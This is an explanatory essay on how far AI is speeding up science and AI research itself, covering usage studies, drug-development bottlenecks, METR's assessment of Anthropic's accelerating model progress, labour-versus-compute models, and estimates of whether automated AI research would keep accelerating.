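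The underlying data has weaknesses too. In *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary, 박 (2026) notes that a language model also judged how capable AI is at each task, and that Anthropic was studying its own product. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69%. The broad patterns hardly changed when the researchers kept only the sessions classified with high confidence.

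Those patterns give some support to the model, because scientists already use AI much less for physical work.

| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Gathering data takes more time than any other activity in the table, yet it accounts for only about one session in nine. Use was lowest for data that scientists have to collect physically, such as clinical or biochemical data. Generating ideas accounted for only 4.2% of Claude sessions, although the scientists in the survey considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. These shares don't measure benefit, because one session that produces a good idea could help research more than many sessions spent editing text.

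The time shares cover only research. 박 reports an estimate that teaching, reviewing and other duties take up about 63% of researchers' working time, which leaves about 15 hours of a 40-hour week for research. AI could therefore increase the amount of research without helping with any research task. If it saved researchers ten hours a week on other duties and they spent all ten on research, their research time would rise by about two thirds.

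### What scientists expect, and what anyone has measured

OpenAI's study of its own users is more optimistic, but most of its figures on speed are based on opinions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had free access to ChatGPT through a programme for academics. Two of the three authors are OpenAI employees, and the third is a paid contractor for the company. Over half of the average scientist's messages were for reading and writing, and the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a correction.

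The researchers also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as efficient for work of the same quality (智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？*, 2026). They thought coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and developing ideas twice as long (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026). About 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI.

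An efficiency of 1.9 is a much larger gain than the speed-up of about 1.2 implied by Codreanu's survey, but the two groups of scientists were asked different questions. Someone can be almost twice as efficient at the work they do with AI and save only seven hours a week. The groups also differed, because the scientists OpenAI asked had signed up for a programme that gave them an AI tool, so they were already interested in AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told Nature that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

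Of the scientists surveyed, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, and about half estimated that some discoveries would come three to six years earlier because of AI. The most common reason they gave for these forecasts was that AI would complete research tasks faster. That is a weaker reason to expect faster discovery in a laboratory that is already waiting for experiments.

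Scientists disagree more about full automation. In Anthropic's survey, about 40% thought AI would carry out entire research projects on its own by 2030, and about 64% thought it would by 2035. Another 16% thought it never would. Most respondents worked in the life and health sciences and already used AI.

None of these surveys counted discoveries. The closest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's trial with social scientists, in which a coding agent led to more projects but no clear increase in papers. However, social science rarely requires a laboratory. The evidence that AI has accelerated experimental science as a whole is therefore still thin, although there is good evidence that it speeds up particular tasks.

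### Following one drug through the slow steps

A drug project has both kinds of delay, since some steps happen on a computer and others in living things. Many modern medicines attach to a particular protein in the body and change what it does. One way to make such a drug is to design a minibinder, a small protein that fits tightly onto the target protein.

Designing a minibinder used to take months of computation and screening per target, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Specialised AI models made this much quicker, though experts often still needed days or weeks to run them and choose among the results. A general model such as Claude can now do part of that work. Making the most promising designs and testing whether they bind to the target still takes weeks in a laboratory.

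Better design can shorten this step by reducing the number of tests a project needs, although each test takes as long as before. If only one design in a hundred works, a laboratory may need several rounds of testing to find a good one, whereas the first round will probably be enough if one in five works.

Once they have a protein that binds well, researchers still have to find out, usually in animals, whether it reaches the right tissue, how long it lasts in the body and whether it is toxic before they can give it to people. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who was central to developing the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, has suggested that some phases of developing a molecule might fall from about four years to one. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As reports that she and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that a whole programme would be hard to shorten below several years. Trials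 take time because patients have to take the drug and doctors have to observe its effects.

Suppose a programme takes 12 years, four of them on the molecule and eight on everything that follows. Cutting the first four years to one brings the total down to nine, a speed-up of 1.33. Even if AI designed the perfect molecule in an afternoon, the programme would still take eight years, and the speed-up would be only 1.5. (The 12 years are an illustration, and real programmes vary widely.)

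Some parts of those eight years are easier to shorten than others. A trial of a heart drug might need 300 heart attacks among its participants before doctors can tell whether the drug prevents them. If 1.5% of participants have one each year, a trial with 10,000 people takes two years and a trial with 20,000 takes one. More money and faster recruitment can therefore shorten the trial. AI might help by finding suitable patients sooner or identifying people at higher risk. But if a side effect appears only after three years of treatment, a one-year trial won't detect it, however many people take part.

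Designing the trial, signing up hospitals, preparing documents for regulators and waiting for decisions also take time. The newsletter's best argument for optimism is that savings at many of these stages could add up to a lot, even if the biological processes take just as long. If those savings cut the eight years of trials to five, and molecule development fell to one year, the 12-year programme would take six, with half of the reduction coming from better-organised trials.

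### Do institutions set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes, and they call for institutional reform. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

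In the Google study, growing backlogs of hypotheses were more common than shrinking ones, which suggests that generating more hypotheses would do little for many laboratories. Peer review could become another constraint. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this. If AI helps scientists write papers faster and journals keep relying on the same number of human reviewers, papers will wait longer for a decision.

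Mathematics is a partial exception. OpenAI published the local smoothing proof eight days after its model found it. Other researchers could run the Lean version without waiting for a journal, and theorems don't need a regulator's approval. Researchers had also spent years building Lean and a shared library of formal results before AI could use them, an institutional change that came early enough to benefit the field. Other fields could make similar preparations, such as agreeing on shared data formats or standard tests.

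It also matters whether a delay comes from an institution or from nature. A regulator can speed up a review by hiring more staff or changing the rules, and an ethics committee can meet every week instead of every month, but neither can make a tumour grow faster in a mouse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is strongest for institutional delays, where better institutions could speed up research without any improvement in AI.

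Automated laboratories could reduce the physical delays. A robot can run instruments for all 168 hours of a week, about four times as long as one person works. It can also start the next experiment as soon as an AI system has interpreted the last one. Anthropic assumed that people would go on doing the physical work when it estimated its figure of three to four times for laboratory sciences. If robots did half of that work in negligible time, only 20% of the original time would remain, and the ceiling under Amdahl's law would rise from 2.5 to 5.

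James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated physical laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials create safety problems that software doesn't. Automation can run many reactions or cell cultures at once, but it doesn't make a day-long reaction or a week-long culture finish sooner. It will therefore probably help most with large numbers of short, similar experiments, such as testing hundreds of candidate molecules, and least with long observations of a single animal or patient.

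## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. The best evidence of how much AI speeds up this research comes from Anthropic, where models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR, which studied the company's internal data, thinks AI is now the main reason. Researchers' work is only one source of progress, so AI must be speeding up that work more than it speeds up the models' improvement. Researchers may be working four to ten times as fast as they would without AI.

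### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the time of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment. The data included scores for models Anthropic never released. METR didn't ask to try those models and worked from the company's records.

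The records also gave the date when most employees could start using a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this date is useful because a model can help build its successor while the public still knows only the previous generation.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of notes on LessWrong, puts the new pace at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old pace was about 15. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

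Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The team wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

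### How solid is the figure of 1.9?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for METR's choices of which models to include and how to construct the scale, which can change the result just as much.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
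| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.63 times, plus the jump |

To put many benchmarks on one scale, analysts have to assume how task difficulty is distributed. A different assumption stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If it compresses the top, where the newest models are, recent gains look smaller. METR's alternatives fit the data about equally well in most cases, so the data don't show which is right. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

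A single jump can also look like a faster trend. If scores normally rise 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds an extra 9 points, the year's total is 24 points, or 1.6 times the usual gain. The following year's gain would be 15 again. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, might have been such a jump. That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that the model cost about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A company can't make its models five times larger every few months.

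The unreleased models make this explanation less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace could fit the data from the public models, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. dprkay found that a jump combined with a moderately faster trend also fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

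METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case comparing it with them would understate its progress.

All these figures describe well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In METR's tests in November, models did badly on tasks requiring judgement, such as designing useful evaluations, so progress on those could be much slower. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on more of the benchmarks, which makes their recent progress harder to measure.

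METR based its conclusion partly on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

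### Separating AI's help from everything else

Part of Anthropic's progress comes from training its models with more and more compute. But compute was also growing before October 2025. If it grows fourfold every year, and each fourfold increase adds five points to the index, the index rises by five points every year and the trend stays straight. Compute could bend the trend upward only by growing faster than before. METR saw the internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

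The remaining explanations for the faster pace are hiring, better training methods that people found on their own, and AI's help with the research. METR could not directly measure how much each contributed. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the pace picked up in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the causes, and one employee METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

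The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Assuming the contributions add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers the most serious rival explanation. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice.

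This fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. It also fits the lower figure METR got when it included all developers. It could explain the start of Anthropic's acceleration at least as well as AI assistance does, and METR agrees that other factors mattered then.

The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted. METR thinks AI has sustained it, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The lasting pace alone is weak evidence for AI's role, because OpenAI's faster pace also continued after 2024, before coding agents could have helped much. A second acceleration at Anthropic would be better evidence, since a company can switch to large-scale reasoning training only once.

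According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that setting up an experiment used to take a day or two, so people left some ideas untested, but with AI they try far more. People still choose and direct most of this work. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon.

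### From faster models back to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in three steps how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Only the second source speeds up when researchers do. If algorithms normally provide a share *s* of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress doubles when

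*sA* + (1 − *s*) = 2, so *A* = 1 + 1/*s*,

where *A* is how many times faster algorithms improve. If algorithms provide two thirds of progress, *A* is 2.5, and if they provide half, it is 3. Cotra also puts *A* at roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of labour when experiment compute stays on its previous trend. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

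The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so staying at the new pace takes more and more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this. Staff numbers still grow at roughly the old rate, so the extra work has to come from AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency used to double once a year, each doubling made the next one 1.4 times as hard, and growth in staff and compute just covered that. With 2.5 doublings a year, difficulty rises 2.3-fold a year, while staff and compute still cover only a 1.4-fold rise. AI has to make up the rest by increasing research effort about 1.66-fold a year. Because of the square-root rule, its speed-up of researchers has to grow by 1.66², or about 2.7-fold a year. A speed-up that started at 6.25 would need to reach about 10 within six months just to keep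 progress at the same pace.

Cotra also arrives at about 10 after several months of faster progress, and calls the figure very uncertain.

### Why another rule gives 3.5

Ryan Greenblatt's rule appears to give a much lower answer. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he models algorithmic progress with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With compute unchanged, doubling algorithmic progress takes about 3.5 times the labour (2^(1/0.55)).

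Greenblatt's figure of 3.5 and Cotra's 10 differ mostly because they measure different things. Greenblatt's is the increase in labour needed to double the pace of algorithmic progress, while Cotra's is the increase needed to double overall progress, including the part that comes from training compute. Greenblatt thinks algorithms provide about two thirds of progress, so they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. By his rule, that takes about 5.3 times the labour. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time leads to Cotra's figure.

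| What changes | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's rule, with algorithmic progress doubled | 3.5 |
| Overall progress doubled instead | 5.3 |
| Labour and experiment compute equally important | 6.3 |
| Algorithms provide half of progress, not two thirds | 9 |
| Ideas have become harder to find (Cotra's estimate) | about 10 |

Greenblatt deliberately leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, because his rule describes how much research effort a company puts in at a given moment. He also helped Cotra with her modelling. Their answers to the same question differ by at most a factor of two, but neither can claim to know the inputs that precisely.

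The exponent on labour is the most important of those inputs. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible as well. At 0.7, doubling overall progress takes 3.7 times the labour, because extra experiments matter less. At 0.3, it takes 21 times, because researchers spend most of their time waiting for compute. Nobody has measured the exponent well enough to exclude either. By Greenblatt's account, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, falls in between, at about 8 times.

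These calculations all assume AI caused the entire doubling. If it raised the pace only to about 1.7 times the old level, as METR's guess of 80% implies, Greenblatt's rule requires a labour speed-up of a little under fourfold.

### Do researchers really work ten times faster?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much faster the company's most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. Cotra thinks this matches her calculation surprisingly well, while METR calls the polls very loose evidence.

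People who answer a quick poll probably think of the tasks they now do with AI, including some they would otherwise have skipped. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gain in value was about half to two thirds of the gain in speed. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, the figure of 12 would fall to roughly 6 to 8. The gap could be larger, because as AI gets faster, more tasks of little value become worth doing.

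Other estimates start from what individual researchers gain. Greenblatt's rule converts each of these into a pace of progress.

| Estimate, all from 2026 | Speed-up of researchers | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's estimate from code output, second quarter | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff survey on Mythos Preview | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
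| Anthropic staff polls, October | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 falls between the last two rows. Greenblatt's and Kwa's estimates imply much less acceleration. Both estimates are for models from the spring and early summer, and Kwa counted only the gain from coding agents, so both could have been right at the time but too low for October.

But AECI scores have been rising faster since October 2025, and the models available then helped researchers much less than today's do. Todd argued in the spring that a labour gain of about 1.6 times from the models of that time would have made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to produce Mythos Preview's scores. METR's finding also surprised forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

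These numbers may mean that AI helped researchers more than outsiders could tell from surveys and code, or that other factors contributed more than METR thinks, especially in the early months. The staff polls support the first explanation, and nostalgebraist's argument supports the second. Better measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers would help decide between them, because a twofold or threefold speed-up is too small to explain a doubling of progress under either Cotra's assumptions or Greenblatt's main ones.

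### What was wrong with the staff surveys

In a February survey, Anthropic employees estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive at the median and 2.5 times at the mean. Anthropic used a staff survey in its risk report that month to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

METR reviewed that report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's own research had already shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one in its summary of the results. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research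 itself.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this judgment on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

By April, the average answer had doubled. Employees put the gain from Mythos Preview at about 4 times (the geometric mean). Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what this meant. An employee who reports a fourfold gain might mean that:

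- AI is worth as much to the company as everyone working four times faster at everything.
- AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first of these is the most useful, because larger teams have to coordinate and last week's work includes tasks people did only because AI made them easy. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. He would rather have the opinions of a few employees who understand these differences than those of an unbiased sample of all employees.

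### From "less than a factor of 2" to a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy, which it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. By the account of Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company meets it when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would have a smaller effect. (Anthropic would also meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.)

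| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| April | Doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one observed |
| August | AI is speeding up research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| Late September | Models are improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before |
| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
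| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The April statement implied that employees would have to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fortyfold gain would make progress more than five times as fast, though he trusts the rule only for gains below about thirtyfold. For such a gain to only double progress, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, less than half of Greenblatt's 0.55. Anthropic may have believed that experiments limited its research that severely. It may also have meant that its survey overstated gains, so an answer of 40 would mean a much smaller real gain. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

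Anthropic also argued that any AI contribution to Mythos Preview's strong results came from the earlier models that helped build it, and so was little evidence of what Mythos Preview itself could do for research. Greenblatt countered that if weaker models had already sped up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up more.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below 2 and attributed the speedup of 2025 mostly to factors other than AI, though it called AI a key factor in the faster pace continuing. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

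METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but complained that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration.

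The later estimates rose as Anthropic added newer models to the AECI trend. Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model, one of its smaller models. METR's estimate of 1.9 also included recent internal models.

Anthropic then changed its position within weeks, in documents for investors ahead of its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The delay occurs because researchers have to find an improvement, train a model with it and test the result before any benchmark score rises, so the trend in October reflects research from months earlier. A company that waits for a clear doubling in the scores will recognise an acceleration only after it has happened.

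Relying on expectations avoids that delay, but it makes the decision harder to check. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but could not publish them. The 10 November filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic expects to accelerate research, by how much, or when.

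## Would faster AI research keep getting faster?

AI research might keep accelerating, but nobody knows for how long. If AI did all the work of improving AI, each improvement would speed up the search for the next one, but the next one would also be harder to find. Estimates suggest that these two effects are close to balanced, and that the odds of research continuing to accelerate for a while are roughly even. A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent that acceleration, though researchers disagree about how much the shortage would matter.

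### Doubling the pace once, or again and again

Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before. If they stay at that pace, they will make six years' worth of progress at the old rate in the next three years. If the pace instead doubles every year, to 4, 8 and then 16 times the old rate, they will make 28 years' worth in the same time.

A new tool can double the pace of research once, but for the pace to keep doubling, AI has to become more useful to researchers faster than their remaining problems become harder. Forethought gives human population as an example of this kind of growth. More people could farm more land and invent better ways of farming, which fed still more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth then slowed because people chose to have fewer children,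 not because they had run out of ideas about farming.

### What r measures

Economists describe the balance with a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The output here is AI software, which means everything that improves AI apart from computing power, such as training methods and data. It doubles when the same results take half the computing power.

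Suppose today's software took 100 years of one researcher's work. If *r* is 1, making the software twice as good requires doubling the total work, so the first doubling takes 100 more years of work and the second takes another 200. But if AI does the research, it does twice as much work per month after the first doubling, so the second takes only as much time as the first.

If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort achieves only half a doubling of software. A full doubling requires four times the total effort, or 300 more years of work, and the one after that requires 1,200 more. That is four times as much work for a workforce that is twice as productive, so it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last and AI supplies twice as much work per month, so the time it takes is multiplied by

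2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

This assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else limits it. In the table, each doubling used to take people eight months, and AI does the first one in a month.

| *r* | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First five doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | about a week | 2.8 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 days | 4 months |
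| 1 | the same | 1 month | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 16 months | 31 months |

At *r* = 0.5, the fourth doubling takes eight months, so the eightfold speed-up is gone. When *r* is above 1, the formula gives the absurd result that software eventually becomes infinitely good, which takes about three and a half months at *r* = 2. Real software must have some limit, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, lower *r* a little with each doubling until it reaches zero.

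They also use a more general formula, 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *p* is below 1 if extra researchers get in one another's way or have to share the same computers. With *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71 times. Progress still accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but any acceleration or slowdown is more gradual.

### Estimating r from past progress

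Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software doubled every six months and effort every nine, for instance, software would double one and a half times for each doubling of effort, so *r* would be 1.5.

Eth and Davidson measured software progress mainly by how quickly the computing power needed for a given result falls. The computing power needed to train image-recognition systems halved about every 16 months, and for language models it halved about every 8 months (with a 95% interval of 5 to 14). The cost of running language models halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months. This measure leaves out new abilities, which they think may matter even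 more but are very hard to count. They measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, which is rough because it ignores how good the researchers are.

Forethought lists estimates of *r* that Epoch AI made for four kinds of software:

| Software | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 |
| Training on ImageNet | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

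If chess programs could write their own successors, an *r* of 0.8 would make each doubling take about 1.2 times as long as the last. So decades of steady improvement in a field don't show that progress would accelerate once machines took over the research.

None of the four is a language model, so the estimates need adjusting. New abilities raise *r*, and limited computing power for experiments lowers it. After these adjustments, Eth and Davidson consider an *r* of 0.5 to 2 reasonable. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last if *r* were 0.4, and 0.6 times as long if it were 3.6. Forethought puts the chance that software research alone would accelerate at about 50%, and Davidson and Houlden put it at about 60%. Much of the adjustment relies on judgement, so the difference between 50% and 60% means little.

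AI could also design better chips, for which Forethought estimates *r* at about 4, and robots could build the factories that make those chips. When several of these loops run together, their *r* values add up. Forethought therefore considers acceleration about 75% likely with software and chip design combined, and about 90% likely if robots also build the chips. But factories take time to build, so a burst of progress in software could come much sooner. All these odds don't account for laws or deliberate decisions to slow down.

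### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after a company fully automated its AI research. In their scenario, the company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software.

The result depends on *r* and two other uncertain numbers. The first is how much automation speeds up software progress at the start. They use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is how far software efficiency can improve before reaching its limits. They put this at between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

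| Progress at recent rates | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

In their model, half of AI progress normally comes from software and half from growth in computing power. With computing power fixed, fitting three years of AI progress into one therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. An eightfold initial speed-up would be enough even at *r* = 1, since it would produce eight years' worth of software progress in a year. Much of the 60% therefore comes from the initial speed-up, and compounding matters more for reaching ten years.

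The eightfold figure deserves as much scrutiny as *r*, and it rests partly on surveys of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say their estimate of the distance to the limits relied especially heavily on guesswork. They also note that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt such a burst would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Even a limited burst could be dramatic, though, because it would start with AI that already matched human researchers.

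### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to sustain progress. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

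The chip figures partly support an intelligence explosion, though many people cite these results against one. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but each one helped so much that machines designing their own chips with the same returns would have improved faster and faster.

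The same method gives a much lower *r* for the whole economy. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it rises by about 29% in the 13 years that research effort takes to double. That is a little over a third of a doubling, so *r* is below 0.4. AI software could behave like chips for a long time, or it could behave more like the economy once researchers have found the easy improvements.

### Can faster thinking make up for a shortage of computers?

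AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model and seeing whether it improves. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares this with building the atomic bomb, which would not have taken half as long if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, because they also needed uranium and plutonium from enormous factories. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a faster team can write and debug its experiments in hours instead of days but still needs computer time, electricity and clean data to run them.

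How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so more labour always helps, even if compute is fixed. Below 1, fixed compute limits how much extra labour can help. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the speed at which algorithms improve. If algorithms also provide half of all progress and training compute grows as before, overall progress could be at most 1.5 times as fast.

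Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the mix of compute and researchers changed with their relative cost. Their estimate depended on what they counted as compute.

In their basic version, they counted all computing power spent on research equally and estimated an elasticity of about 2.6. Compute and labour would then be good substitutes, so a shortage of compute would do little to stop an acceleration. In the other version, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the leading models, so they counted how many experiments of that size a company could afford. This gave an elasticity close to zero, in which case faster researchers would achieve almost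 nothing without more compute.

An elasticity of exactly zero is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recent speed-up, unless the company also found ways to run many more experiments. But four companies over a decade provide too little data to choose between the two versions. The forecasts are also about companies with hundreds of times more research labour per chip than they are used to, which never happened in those years.

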